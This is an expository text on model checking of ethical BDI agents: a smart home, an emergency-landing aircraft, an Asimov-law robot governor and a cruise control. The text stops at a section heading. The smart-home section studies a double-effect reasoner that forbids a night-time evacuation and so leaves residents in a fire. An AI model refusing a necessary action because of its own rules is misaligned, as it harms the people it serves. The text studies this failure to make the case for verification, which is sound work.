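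Even with the right plan, the agent evacuates only if it eventually executes that plan. GWENDOLEN takes one step from each intention in turn, so an intention that is ready to run cannot normally wait forever. This turn-taking can also cause problems. Dennis gives the example of a robot that finds rubble and has a plan to turn on its warning lights and then lift the rubble. Before it turns on the lights, an alarm sounds, which gives it a second intention, to move to a safe square. The robot turns on the lights, moves to the safe square, then returns to the first intention and performs the lifting action two squares away from the rubble.

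GWENDOLEN's remedy is a lock, which makes the agent work on only one intention until the program unlocks it. The robot can then finish lifting before it responds to the alarm. But a lock also removes the guarantee that every other intention will eventually run. If a smart home locked an intention that kept trying to quiet the children and never succeeded, the evacuation would never start, and the required-action property would fail even though the program contains a plan for a fire.

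*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) sets out the rules of AgentSpeak, in which one function selects the next event to handle and another selects the next intention to work on. When the agent comes to believe there is a fire, it evacuates only if the first function selects that event and the second selects the resulting intention. The rules don't specify how the functions choose, so each agent can have its own priorities. They would allow a function that always selected noise events before fire events, and if there were always another noise event waiting, the agent would never evacuate.

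Computer scientists call the missing condition *fairness*. *Progress, Fairness and Justness in Process Algebra* (2015) distinguishes two versions. Write *ready* for "the agent could now carry out the evacuation step". Weak fairness then means that if the step stays ready from some point on, the agent eventually carries it out:

□(□ready ⇒ ◇D(evacuate))

Strong fairness requires this even if the step keeps becoming unavailable, provided that it is ready infinitely often:

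□(□◇ready ⇒ ◇D(evacuate))

The difference between weak and strong fairness matters if the intention about the noisy children repeatedly locks and unlocks. The evacuation step then keeps becoming ready but never stays ready. Weak fairness allows the agent to skip it every time, whereas strong fairness requires the agent to take it eventually.

Some languages include fairness in their definition. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, which defines GOAL, counts only weakly fair runs as runs of an agent. This excludes any run in which an action is always possible from some point on but the agent never selects it. For other languages, the person doing the verification has to decide whether to assume fairness. If the model allows any choice of intention, a model checker will return a run in which the agent ignores the evacuation forever, unless it assumes fairness. A proof that assumes fairness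 depends on the real scheduler being fair. Program model checking needs no assumption about the agent's selection code because it executes that code.

Fairness does not ensure that every agent evacuates in time. If a Kantian JUNO chose arbitrarily among the permitted actions instead of using utilities, fairness would make it evacuate eventually in a fire that lasted, because evacuation would be available in every turn. But if the detector reported the fire only once, the agent might do nothing in that turn and then lose the belief that there was a fire. Evacuating would still be permitted, so fairness would still make the agent do it eventually, possibly months after the fire. The property would hold, since it requires only that an evacuation follow at some point.

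The formula therefore does not guarantee a safe household, because the agent may be wrong about whether there is a fire, its attempt to evacuate may fail, and "eventually" sets no deadline.

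## The smart home that would not evacuate

The evacuation rule held for JUNO's utilitarian and Kantian agents but failed for a third version of the home, which followed the principle of double effect. Dennis and Fisher explained in 2024 that this version would leave its residents inside if a fire broke out after dark. It believed there was a fire, valued safety far more than saving electricity, and had an option that would have got everyone out. Its ethical reasoner ruled that option out because people needed the lights on to leave.

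### The principle of double effect

The principle comes from Catholic theology. It permits a person to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as a means of doing good.

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) shows the difference with two cases. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a track where it will kill one. HERA, the component that judges actions for JUNO, permits diverting the trolley because the one person's death does nothing to save the five. In the other, a care robot tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will be sent to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes the lie, exercises and becomes healthier. HERA forbids the lie because his false belief is what makes him exercise.

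HERA tells a means from a side effect with the same "but-for" test of causation that its Kantian reasoner uses. It sets the possible cause to false, ignores whatever normally determines it, and recalculates everything that depends on it. Without his false belief, Mr Smith no longer exercises, so the belief is a cause of his health. In the trolley case, the death of the one person on the track is a side effect, because the trolley has still been diverted and the five survive even if that person doesn't die.

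An action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself has a utility of at least zero.
2. Every intended consequence has a utility of at least zero.
3. At least one intended consequence has a utility above zero.
4. No bad consequence causes a good one.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

Only the fifth condition weighs the good against the bad. Under the fourth, a harm of −1 that brings about a good of 10 is as unacceptable as a harm of −9 that brings about the same good. Dennis and Fisher's formula for the fourth condition is stricter than this wording, because it requires everything that a bad consequence causes to be bad, so a harm that caused something neutral would also violate it.

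### A fire at night

The model in Dennis and Fisher has two actions, turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation. Four mechanisms describe what follows from them:

```
lights_on          := turn_lights_on
people_can_see     := lights_on ∨ daylight
people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt ∧ people_can_see
people_are_safe    := people_leave_house ∨ ¬danger_in_house
```

Under the third line, the important one, an evacuation attempt gets people out only if they can see. Having the lights on has a utility of −1 because it uses resources, and people being safe has a utility of 10. No other utilities are stated, so the calculations below treat them as zero. The calculations also assume that a fire means danger in the house, an assumption the published example leaves out.

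The home has four options. Dennis and Fisher's general definition allows only one action per option, so doing both has to count as one combined action. Because HERA looks only one action ahead, without the combined action it would find no way to get anyone out at night.

| Option in a fire at night | Can people see? | Do they leave? | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | no | no | 0 |
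| Turn on the lights only | yes | no | −1 |
| Attempt an evacuation only | no | no | 0 |
| Do both | yes | yes | 9 |

A utilitarian home would do both, but double effect forbids it. By the but-for test, the lights being on is a cause of people's safety, because with the lights off they cannot see, so they do not leave and are not safe. Since having the lights on has negative utility, the option violates the fourth condition.

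The other three options also fail, because none has a total above zero. HERA therefore returns an empty set of permissible actions, and JUNO defaults to doing nothing. In Lindner and colleagues' results, the principle instead does not apply to refraining, because refraining has no direct consequences. This would not help the residents either, since doing nothing would be the only option left.

### Checking all five conditions

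Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure to the fourth condition, but their published figures violate other conditions too. They list people leaving as the intended consequence of an evacuation attempt, and the lights being on as the intended consequence of turning them on. The table below gives the result for each condition if the combined action has both intentions. The last column shows a daytime fire, when no lights are needed.

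| Condition | Night: lights and evacuation | Day: evacuation only |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Action not bad | met | met |
| 2. Nothing bad intended | violated (lights on, −1) | met |
| 3. Something good intended | violated (leaving is worth 0) | violated (leaving is worth 0) |
| 4. No bad means to a good end | violated | met |
| 5. Positive total | met (9) | met (10) |

On these figures, the home would not evacuate by day either, and the lights would not be the cause. Dennis and Fisher call the example a simplified version of the model they developed, so simplifying it may have introduced the extra violations.

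Changing the intentions is enough to reproduce the failure that Dennis and Fisher describe. Suppose the home attempts an evacuation to make people safe, and turns on the lights so that people can see. Dennis and Fisher use the second as an example of an intention. The night-time option then violates only the fourth condition, and the daytime evacuation meets all five.

With these intentions, the home could also turn on the lights during a *daytime* evacuation. The lights would serve no purpose, so they would not be a means to anything, and the total would still be 9. The home may therefore waste electricity during an evacuation but may not use it to make one possible. This follows from the distinction between means and side effects, which seems sensible in the trolley case but absurd when applied to a light bulb.

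Dennis and Fisher require exactly one mechanism for every consequence, but `danger_in_house` has none, so nothing links fire to danger. If a program treated `danger_in_house` as false by default, people would count as safe wherever they were, and doing nothing would score 10. The home would then fail to evacuate because `danger_in_house` was false, not because of the lights.

The example appeared in talks before the 2024 paper. Dennis's 2021 workshop slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, include the mechanism from fire to danger. They also give people leaving the house a utility of −1, and being able to see a utility of 0 or 2, depending on the context. Her 2023 slides use the same numbers. If leaving has negative utility, it is a bad consequence that causes safety, so the fourth condition forbids evacuation by day as well. The JUNO case study avoided this by setting the utility of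 leaving to zero during a fire, but the slides do not include that adjustment.

Both sets of slides also summarise double effect without the rule about means. Their summaries include the conditions that the good effects outweigh the bad and that there are no bad intentions, so someone who knew the example only from the talks would look for the fault in the home's intentions. Dennis and Fisher place the program for this home in the `juno/smarthome` folder of the MCAPL Project's public code. That program, rather than the simplified example, would show which of these conditions the home violated.

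### How the fault came to light

Dennis and Fisher say they encountered the problem while developing the system, but they do not claim that the model checker found it. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that they "attempted to verify" that the home always evacuates in a fire, day or night. That is consistent with a failed check, but they do not describe a counterexample or a run of AJPF on this version.

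The case is therefore weak evidence that model checking finds faults that other methods miss. AJPF would have caught this fault because it searches all contexts, including a fire at night, but any simulated fire at night would also have revealed it. The cause would then have been easy to trace, because HERA records which conditions an action meets or violates.

The fault might have shown up even without a fire. With a value of 2 for being able to see, having the lights on during an ordinary evening is a bad consequence that causes a good one. The principle forbids turning them on, so the residents would have no light every night.

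### Why approval by the residents is not enough

Dennis and Fisher published the example to answer an argument that such systems need no verification. According to this argument, if a system's values are written down explicitly, the people it affects can read and approve them. One could then call the system "correct by construction", since it does what its stakeholders approved.

Suppose the residents of this home are asked to approve its model. A reasonable person could agree that having the lights on costs a little, that safety is worth much more than that, that people need to see in order to leave, and that it is wrong to use harm as a means to a good end. That person would then have approved a home that leaves them in a fire. Dennis and Fisher think many people would miss this, particularly if they have no training in working through the consequences of a set of rules. Translating the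 formulas into plain English would make each line easier to understand, but the problem comes from the way the lines combine.

The best evidence for their argument is that they missed the problem themselves. They say they had not fully grasped the conditions for double effect, although both had co-authored the 2018 poster by Bentzen and colleagues, which states all five conditions and applies them to a smart home. In the poster's example, playing a video game is bad for the child but keeps the child quiet, so under double effect the home must not turn the game on. The case of the lights has the same structure, with electricity use in place of screen time. A household can hardly be expected to recognise such a case when people who had already published one did not recognise the next.

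This is only one anecdote, and Dennis and Fisher did not test how often stakeholders overlook such consequences. It is also evidence only against approving the ingredients of a decision. Residents could instead approve a list of what the home does in each situation, where they would quickly notice "fire at night: do nothing". But someone would have to run or check the program to produce that list, so this kind of approval still depends on verification.

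Designers could also ask people about their values more carefully before building the system. Dennis and Fisher reply that this is not always possible, because a home might learn its users' values over time, leaving no final model to approve. They suggest that the system could re-check itself against standard scenarios whenever its values change, and warn the user if the results conflict with ordinary ethics.

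The suggestion works only if people agree on the scenarios. A house fire is an easy case because hardly anyone would dispute the right answer. In the 2025 slides *Evaluating Machine Ethics*, Dennis still finds few standard examples for machine ethics in general, and no standard properties that a system should have.

### Moving the cost of the lights

The authors of the original JUNO paper could not agree on how to fix the home. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on. In the model, this means setting the utility of `lights_on` to zero and adding one more line:

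```
electricity_used := lights_on
```

The −1 is now assigned to `electricity_used`. If HERA sets that to false, the lights stay on, and people can still see and leave. The negative consequence is now a side effect, so the fourth condition no longer forbids the evacuation. The total is still 9. With the published intentions, however, the home would still violate the third condition because it would intend nothing of positive value.

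There was some precedent for this. In Dennis and colleagues' 2021 paper, a worked example attaches the −1 to electricity consumed, whereas the case study description attaches a small negative value to turning on the lights. The choice makes no difference to a utilitarian, because the total is the same, but under the doctrine of double effect it determines whether people get out.

An obvious objection is that the lamps, the wiring and the bill are all the same, and only the description was adjusted until it gave the desired answer. The new description is also physically odd, since a lamp shines because it draws current. One can reply that the harm lies in using up a resource, not in the current itself, and that people would see just as well if that loss could somehow be undone.

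That defence is plausible, but it would also justify actions that the fourth condition should forbid. In the case of Mr Smith, a modeller could give his false belief a utility of zero and add a further consequence, that he has been wronged, with a utility of −1. His health does not depend on having been wronged, so HERA would now permit the lie, with a total utility of 4. The same change would let the home on the 2018 poster use the video game to keep the child quiet. If a modeller can always assign the harm to a further consequence in this way, the fourth condition no longer forbids anything.

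Developers therefore need a justification for a repair that does not depend on the answer they want. For example, they could decide that resource costs always count as further consequences, while harms to people remain part of the events that constitute them. They would have to apply that rule to every scenario, including those whose answers they already liked, and rerun all the checks.

A simpler option in JUNO would be to set the cost of the lights to zero in the fire context, which already does this for the cost of leaving. This would be easy to justify, since nobody minds using electricity to escape a fire. But the developers would need to make the same exception for a gas leak or a flood, and these exceptions would not help on an ordinary evening.

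They could also change the principle in an emergency. In *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, Bentzen (2016) argues that different principles suit different situations. For most civilian robots, he favours a principle that makes most people better off and no one worse off. In disasters where many lives are at stake, he would allow less strict principles, such as double effect or, in very remote cases, utilitarianism. The smart home shows that even double effect can be too strict in an emergency. JUNO would need new machinery to switch principles, because its contexts can change utilities, goals and facts, but not the reasoner that uses them.

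### Attempting an evacuation in the dark

Suppose a programmer gives up on the ethical model and adds a blunt rule, that in a fire the home attempts an evacuation whatever HERA permits. The home now passes the original check:

□(B(fire) ⇒ ◇D(evacuate))

But the rule does not mention the lights. In a fire at night, the home sounds the alarm, nobody can see the way out, and everyone stays inside. D(evacuate) is still true. In the table above, this option has a total of 0, the same as doing nothing.

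The home controls the lights, and its own mechanisms imply that an evacuation in the dark will fail. This weakens the usual reason for requiring an attempt rather than a result, which is that an agent does not control the world. If the home could have predicted that its attempt would fail, the attempt hardly counts as trying to get people out.

A better property would require an attempt that can work. Since the combined action counts as one action, it can have its own name, `evacuate_with_lights`. Let *lit* stand for an evacuation attempt in which people should be able to see:

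lit = D(evacuate_with_lights) ∨ (D(evacuate) ∧ B(day))

The stronger property is then

□(B(fire) ⇒ ◇lit)

The blunt home violates this in a run where a fire starts at night and day never comes. The double-effect home violates it too, because it does nothing. A utilitarian home with the utilities above satisfies it. At night it chooses the combined action, which scores 9, and during the day it attempts an evacuation without the lights, which scores 10.

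The check exposes the fault only because the verification environment unrealistically allows night to last forever. If a programmer changed the environment so that day always followed night, the blunt home might pass. It could attempt an evacuation at midnight and do nothing else until morning. At dawn, `evacuate` would still be its most recent action and it would believe that it was day, so *lit* would become true several hours too late.

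One could go further and require a result:

□(B(fire) ⇒ ◇B(house_empty))

Even a well-designed home would fail this check because, as with the rubble-lifting robot, the sensors might never report success. The requirement needs an assumption about the residents and the sensors:

□(lit ⇒ ◇B(house_empty))

This means that whenever the home attempts an evacuation in which people should be able to see, it eventually believes that the house is empty. Together with the stronger property, it implies the result, because a fire leads to a lit evacuation attempt and a lit attempt leads to the belief that everyone has left. AJPF can check the first step, which is a fact about the program. The second is a claim about people, doors and sensors that is false if someone is unconscious, an exit is blocked, or the smoke is too thick for the lights to help.

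## An aircraft choosing where to land and a robot guarding a person

The smart home had to get people out in every fire, but for some agents the right action depends on which options they have. An aircraft making an emergency landing should use an empty field if it can reach one, but it may find only a road, or only a field with people in it. Dennis, Fisher and their collaborators checked an agent that makes this choice, and later a robot that keeps a person away from danger.

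### Flying by the rules

Before turning to emergencies, Fisher and colleagues checked whether an agent could follow ordinary flying rules. An autonomous aircraft should be at least as good as a human pilot, but that standard is hard to define, so they started with the Rules of the Air, which pilots in Britain must obey. According to *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), the rules run to some 15,000 words, and formalising them all would not be practical. Fisher and colleagues chose three and used AJPF to verify a property for each.

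| Rule | Property |
|---|---|
| If two aircraft approach head-on and may collide, each turns right | □(B(objectIsApproaching) ⇒ B(direction(right))) |
| Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise | □((B(changeHeading) ∧ B(nearAerodrome) ∧ ¬B(toldOtherwise)) ⇒ ¬B(direction(right))) |
| Do not taxi without permission | □(B(taxiing) ⇒ B(taxiClearanceGiven)) |

The agent got its information from a simulated sensor unit, navigation manager and air traffic controller. Fisher and colleagues do not report how many states AJPF explored or how long the checks took.

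All three properties relate beliefs that the agent holds at the same moment, so none of them is a required-action property. The head-on approach property is stricter than a required-action property because it has no ◇ that would let the agent postpone the turn. It is also weaker, because an agent that wrongly believed it was flying to the right would satisfy it.

The first two properties can also conflict. Suppose an aircraft with no special instructions is changing heading near an aerodrome when another aircraft approaches head-on. The first property requires the agent to believe that its direction is to the right, and the second forbids this. If both properties hold for the same program and environment, the agent never has all the triggering beliefs at once. That may be harmless, since *changeHeading* refers to turns made for navigation, and the agent might drop this belief when it starts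 to avoid a collision. But it could mean that the simulated components never produced the situation. Fisher and colleagues note that verification can expose inconsistencies in the rules themselves.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) treats such checks as necessary but not sufficient, just as human pilots must pass many tests besides the one on the Rules of the Air.

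### Four places to land

In an emergency, every available plan may do some harm. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, therefore gave a BDI agent an ethical policy, which is a list of principles ranked by how bad it is to violate them. Dennis and Fisher, describing the study again in 2024, list four principles for the aircraft, with the most serious first:

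1. Do not harm people.
2. Do not harm animals.
3. Do not damage the aircraft itself.
4. Do not damage property.

The agent prefers plans that violate fewer and less serious principles. It has up to four places to land.

| Landing place | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Empty field | none |
| Empty public road | 4, because of possible damage to infrastructure |
| Field with overhead power lines | 4, because of possible damage to infrastructure and objects on the ground |
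| Field with people in it | 1 |

Dennis and colleagues used model checking to check the agent's behaviour for every combination of available landing places. With four places, there are 16 combinations. In eight of them the empty field is available, and the policy favours it. In six the empty field is unavailable, but the aircraft can reach the road, the field with power lines or both. Landing on the road violates the same principle as landing in the field with power lines, so the policy does not favour either. In one combination only the field with people is available, and in the last there is nowhere to land.

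One of the properties they checked was that the aircraft lands on a public road only if no empty field is available. In the notation used here, it could be written as

□(D(land_on_road) ⇒ ¬B(empty_field))

This rules out a bad landing but does not require a good one. An aircraft that circled until it ran out of fuel would satisfy it. A required-action property would have to include the option in its trigger:

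□((B(emergency) ∧ B(empty_field)) ⇒ ◇D(land_in_field))

But now the requirement is too strong. If people walked into the field before the aircraft came down, the agent would still have to attempt the landing. The right-hand side needs a way out:

□((B(emergency) ∧ B(empty_field)) ⇒ ◇(D(land_in_field) ∨ ¬B(empty_field)))

The agent must now either land in the field or stop believing the field is empty. The smart home's rule needed no such exception because nothing that happened after the fire started could make evacuation the wrong choice.

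The check also assumes that the violations listed in the table's second column are correct, so AJPF can show only that the agent chooses correctly given that list. For example, hitting a power line would probably damage the aircraft, which would violate the third principle as well as the fourth. If the table listed both violations, the agent should always prefer the road to the field with power lines.

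### A robot that ranks its options by Asimov's laws

The aircraft was hypothetical, but in 2019 Bremner, Dennis and colleagues checked the ethical reasoning of a real robot in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They put two small humanoid robots in an arena with one object marked as dangerous and another as safe. One robot stood in for a person who did not know about the danger. The other had an additional BDI agent, the governor, which decided which task the robot should carry out.

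A simulator predicted the outcome of each task. If every task would let the person get too close to the danger, the governor triggered a planner, which added three more tasks. In each, the robot would walk to a point on the person's predicted path and block the way.

The governor ranked the tasks by the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a person or, through inaction, let a person come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. Bremner and colleagues chose the laws because they are simple and well known, not because they thought them a good code of ethics. In one trial, the "person" ordered the robot to go to the dangerous object, then walked towards the object too. The robot blocked the person's path before obeying the order.

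Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, tried to verify an earlier robot that gave each task a single score. Arbitrary numbers make the search space very large or even infinite, so the new governor compares tasks in pairs instead. For each law, either task *a* is better, task *b* is better, or neither is. Two tasks count as equal on the first law if both keep the person far enough from danger, which in most of the trials meant 1.5 metres. The governor chooses using the highest law on which the tasks differ. If they are equal on all three, it prefers a shorter walk when the person is close to danger, and otherwise a longer wait at the meeting point.

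AJPF could check the governor without being given any distances. The verification environment supplied each of the three possible results for every comparison, and AJPF searched all the combinations. Comparing two tasks under three laws gives 3³ = 27 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 27³ = 19,683 combinations before counting the tie-breakers.

Bremner and colleagues wrote one property for each law. If the governor selects task *a*, then for any other task *b*:

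- *b* is not safer for the person than *a*.
- If *b* brings the robot closer to where it was ordered to go, then *a* is safer for the person.
- If *b* is safer for the robot, then *a* is either safer for the person or closer to where the robot was ordered to go.

This list follows the paper's explanation in words because the printed formulas do not quite match it. As the paper defines the comparison symbol, the first formula would forbid the governor from choosing the task that is safer for the person.

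The robot violates the third law only if every plan that would be safer for it does worse on the first or second law. Dennis and Fisher summarise this less precisely, saying that the robot violates the third law only if all the other plans violate the first or second.

| Number of tasks | Circular comparisons allowed? | States | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | does not arise | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
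| Three | yes | not completed | stopped after a week |
| Three | no | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The restriction in the last row came from a fourth property. The first three would hold even if the governor never selected anything, so Bremner and colleagues also checked that it eventually selects one of the three tasks. AJPF quickly found a counterexample in which the environment reported that *a* was better than *b*, *b* better than *c*, and *c* better than *a*. No task was then the best, so the governor selected none.

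The real robot bases its comparisons on distances, which should not produce such a circle. Bremner and colleagues therefore excluded circular results, and AJPF proved the fourth property in about three days. They also assumed that no two tasks have exactly the same score. If two tasks tied for best on every measure, including the tie-breaker, the governor would again select nothing, and the person would keep walking towards the danger.

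AJPF checked a Java model of the governor's Python rules, not the Python program. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore had the slowness of program model checking without its main advantage. They considered three tasks enough for the check because the planner adds three. But in the rescue trials the governor chose among five tasks: the two objects and the three points on the person's path. A ranking that works for three tasks very probably works for five, but AJPF did not verify this.

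The four properties cover the choice between tasks but not the step that triggers the planner. If a fault prevented that step, the robot would have only the original tasks, all of which let the person reach the danger. The governor would choose the least bad of them and still satisfy all four properties.

### Two kinds of ethical property

Dennis and Fisher use these cases to distinguish two classes of property. The first concerns whether a program applies its ethical theory correctly, which is often checked by showing that it always chooses the least unethical option according to that theory. The second concerns whether the program has the right ethical rules. To check this, people choose a scenario, decide what should happen in it, and verify that the program does that. Dennis and Fisher compare the distinction to the one between verification and validation.

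The governor's properties show that it applies Asimov's laws correctly, but not that a robot following those laws is desirable. The property about the road and the empty field checks whether the aircraft's principles and their ranking produce the behaviour people want.

Suppose a programmer accidentally ranked damage to property as worse than harm to people. Given a choice between a road and a field with people in it, the aircraft would land in the field. It would still pass a check that it chooses the least unethical option under the policy it was given, but it would fail a check that it lands among people only when it has nowhere else to land.

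The fire rule is a check on the ethical rules themselves. It does not mention utilities, duties or rankings, and people can agree on the answer before the program runs. The same formula can therefore test a home that follows utilitarianism, Kantian ethics or the doctrine of double effect. A home can apply double effect correctly and still fail the test.

### Scenarios that nobody thought of

A scenario check can find a fault only if someone has thought of a scenario that reveals it. AJPF tries every combination of the options it receives, but it cannot add new ones. None of the four landing places involves harm to animals or, according to the table, damage to the aircraft. The second and third principles therefore never affect the choice, and swapping them would not change the results. The four principles form six pairs, and the landing places test only one, people against property. Each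 place also violates at most one principle, so the scenario does not test how the agent weighs several minor violations against one serious one.

Developers could close part of this gap by adding a field of cattle and a lake in which the aircraft would sink, so that the options cover all six pairs. The model checker would then have 64 combinations of landing places to check, which is still a small number. But this method works only for principles already in the program. If the road were the only route to a hospital, landing on it could lead to deaths, and the agent would still treat the landing as a risk to property.

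A broad rule depends less on the developers' imagination. The fire rule applies whenever the home believes there is a fire, even in combinations of circumstances that nobody considered individually. But it covers only the facts that the developers put in the model.

Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan (2026) propose in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* that researchers build and maintain a shared set of scenarios. They criticise the field for relying on toy examples and on dilemmas that divide people. Someone buying a household robot is more likely to want to know whether it will interrupt its work to stop a child from falling down the stairs than how it would resolve such a dilemma. Earlier collections include one gathered from the public and one about robots that care for older people, but both describe their scenarios informally, so someone would have to translate them before a program could use them.

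Such a set would let one team test its program on situations another team had thought of. Because people often disagree about the right answer, Dennis and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should allow a range of acceptable outcomes. The policy in the landing study is a simple example, as it accepts either the road or the field with power lines when there is no empty field.

They also argue that a scenario should not list the options, because a machine in the real world has to work out its options itself. During verification, both the aircraft and the governor received their options ready-made. A scenario that began with sensor readings would also test whether the aircraft detects the empty field.

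## A cruise control verified under assumptions about its driver

Bremner and colleagues had to rule out circular comparisons before AJPF could finish checking the robot governor with three tasks. Leaving out input that should never occur can save a lot of time, but the result then depends on that input never occurring. In a car, whether it occurs may depend on what the driver does with the pedals.

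In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018), Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues checked a cruise-control agent under two assumptions about its driver. From the same assumptions they generated a runtime monitor, a program that watches the running system and reports when the driver breaks one of them.

### The agent and its four facts

The agent, a program in a variant of GWENDOLEN, receives four facts from the software that processes the sensor data:

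- *safe*: it is safe to accelerate.
- *at_speed_limit*: the car has reached the speed limit.
- *driver_accelerates*: the driver is pressing the accelerator.
- *driver_brakes*: the driver is pressing the brake.

Its goal is to reach the speed limit. It accelerates if it believes that this is safe and that the driver is using neither pedal. If the driver presses the accelerator, the agent obeys only if it believes that accelerating is safe. It brakes when the driver brakes, and also when conditions stop being safe, for which it has this plan:

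```
-safe : { ~driver_brakes, ~safe, ~braking }
        <- -accelerating, +braking, perf(brake);
```

The trigger, `-safe`, occurs when the agent loses the belief *safe*, and `~` means "not". The agent drops its belief that it is accelerating, adds a belief that it is braking, and then brakes.

### Sixteen possible inputs at every step

In the simplest verification environment, any subset of the four facts can arrive each time the agent acts. Four facts have 2⁴ = 16 subsets, and each additional fact doubles that number. Since any subset can follow any other, there are 256 sequences of two inputs and more than a million sequences of five. AJPF can skip sequences that lead back to states it has already visited, but it still has to try up to 16 continuations from every state where new input arrives.

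Ferrando and colleagues call this an *unstructured* environment, in which any facts can arrive in any order. Dennis and colleagues recommended it in 2014 because the result then holds whatever information the agent receives, and nobody has to predict how the world will behave. However, AJPF then also spends time checking situations such as a driver pressing both pedals at once.

A *structured* environment rules out some combinations or sequences. For the cruise control, Ferrando and colleagues assumed that the driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time, and that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. Each assumption excludes four of the 16 subsets, and two subsets violate both, so ten remain.

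The paper's formula for generating the subsets is stricter than this. It requires exactly one fact of each excluded pair to be true, which would leave only four subsets, none with the driver's feet off both pedals. The paper's explanation in words excludes only the case where both facts are true, so the formula is probably a slip.

### What AJPF proved

The property concerns what happens when the car stops being safe:

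□(B(safe) ⇒ □◇(B(safe) ∨ B(braking)))

The combination □◇ means "again and again, without end". Once the car has believed that it is safe, it must keep returning to a state in which it believes either that it is safe or that it is braking. The part after the first arrow is equivalent to

□(¬B(safe) ⇒ ◇(B(safe) ∨ B(braking)))

In this form, the property resembles the one for the aircraft and the empty field, which requires an action but allows an exception. Whenever the car does not believe it is safe, it must eventually believe that it is braking, unless it becomes safe again first.

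The property begins with B(safe) because the braking plan responds to the *loss* of that belief. If the car never believes it is safe, the plan never starts, and without the opening condition AJPF would return such a run as a counterexample. Ferrando and colleagues say they would have preferred to start the car in a safe state, but that this would have complicated the example. The result therefore does not cover a driver who switches on the cruise control when conditions are already unsafe, in which case the agent would wait for them to improve without braking.

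The right-hand side also refers to a belief about braking instead of the action itself. The agent adds that belief just before it brakes, so the property would still hold if a programmer deleted `perf(brake)` from the plan. A version with D(brake) would fail, exposing the mistake.

AJPF needed 4,906 states and 32 minutes 17 seconds to prove the property in the unstructured environment. Under the two assumptions, it needed 1,677 states and 8 minutes 22 seconds, about a third of the states and a quarter of the time.

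The team published two other versions of the experiment in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) and *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021).

| Version | Without assumptions | With assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Short paper, 2018 | 949 states, 18 min 55 s | 355 states, 4 min 45 s |
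| Full paper, 2018 | 4,906 states, 32 min 17 s | 1,677 states, 8 min 22 s |
| Follow-up, 2021 | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s |

The papers do not explain why the totals differ so much, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. In every row, the assumptions remove about 60 to 65% of the states.

The 2021 figures rest on a different pair of assumptions. Ferrando and colleagues kept the one about accelerating only when it is safe, but replaced the one about the two pedals with the assumption that the driver has to accelerate before the car can reach the speed limit. They reasoned that a car must accelerate to get there, but the agent can also accelerate the car by itself, as cruise control is meant to. The check therefore left out ordinary runs in which the agent brings the car to the limit before the driver touches the accelerator.

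### One description for the check and the monitor

An assumption in a verification environment is easy to forget, because it may exist only as a few lines of Java. Dennis and colleagues warned in 2014 that such assumptions can be embedded so deeply in a model that even the modellers forget them.

A verification can depend on many assumptions. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017) checked that a taxi agent written in GWENDOLEN chooses to hit the least damaging obstacle when it cannot avoid a collision. They assumed a square grid in which obstacles never move and the taxi goes one square at a time in one of four directions. These simplifications were reasonable for studying the agent's plans, but such a check includes no way to alert the operator of a real taxi when an obstacle starts to move.

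Ferrando and colleagues addressed this by writing the assumptions down once and using them twice. They used *trace expressions*, a notation for describing which sequences of events can occur. Here an event is the arrival of a fact, the removal of a fact or an action by the agent. The assumption that the driver accelerates only when it is safe becomes a small machine with three states:

| Current state | Permitted changes | Forbidden event |
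|---|---|---|
| Not safe, driver not accelerating | it becomes safe | the driver accelerates |
| Safe, driver not accelerating | the driver accelerates, or it stops being safe | none |
| Safe, driver accelerating | the driver stops accelerating | it stops being safe |

For model checking, a translator turns the trace expression into Java code that lists the permitted subsets of facts and picks one at random. For monitoring, a program in the logic language Prolog starts in the appropriate state and follows the events as they happen. If an event is not permitted in the current state, the program reports an error.

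The last row of the table makes the assumption stronger than it sounds. Suppose a driver is accelerating on a clear road and the car in front suddenly brakes. The driver's foot is still on the accelerator when *safe* disappears, so the assumption fails even though the driver has done nothing reckless. To satisfy it, the driver would have to lift their foot before the sensors report the danger.

The method works only if the Java code and the monitor interpret the trace expression in the same way. Ferrando and colleagues left a proof of this for later work, but they had some evidence for it. When they left out the assumptions, the generated environment produced 4,906 states, the same number as their handwritten one.

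Trace expressions can also describe patterns that linear temporal logic cannot, such as a rover putting down exactly as many soil samples as it collected, whatever that number is. The cruise control did not need this, and the notation is hard to read. For the 2021 version, the team therefore designed a language called EAASL, which a compiler translates into trace expressions. In EAASL, the assumption in the table is a single line:

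```
when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe
```

Notations from static verification also let developers use one description before and after deployment. In *Varanus*, Luckcuck, Ferrando and Faruq (2025) built a runtime monitor around CSP, a language that describes sequences of events and is normally used to verify a system before it runs.

### When AJPF cannot finish without assumptions

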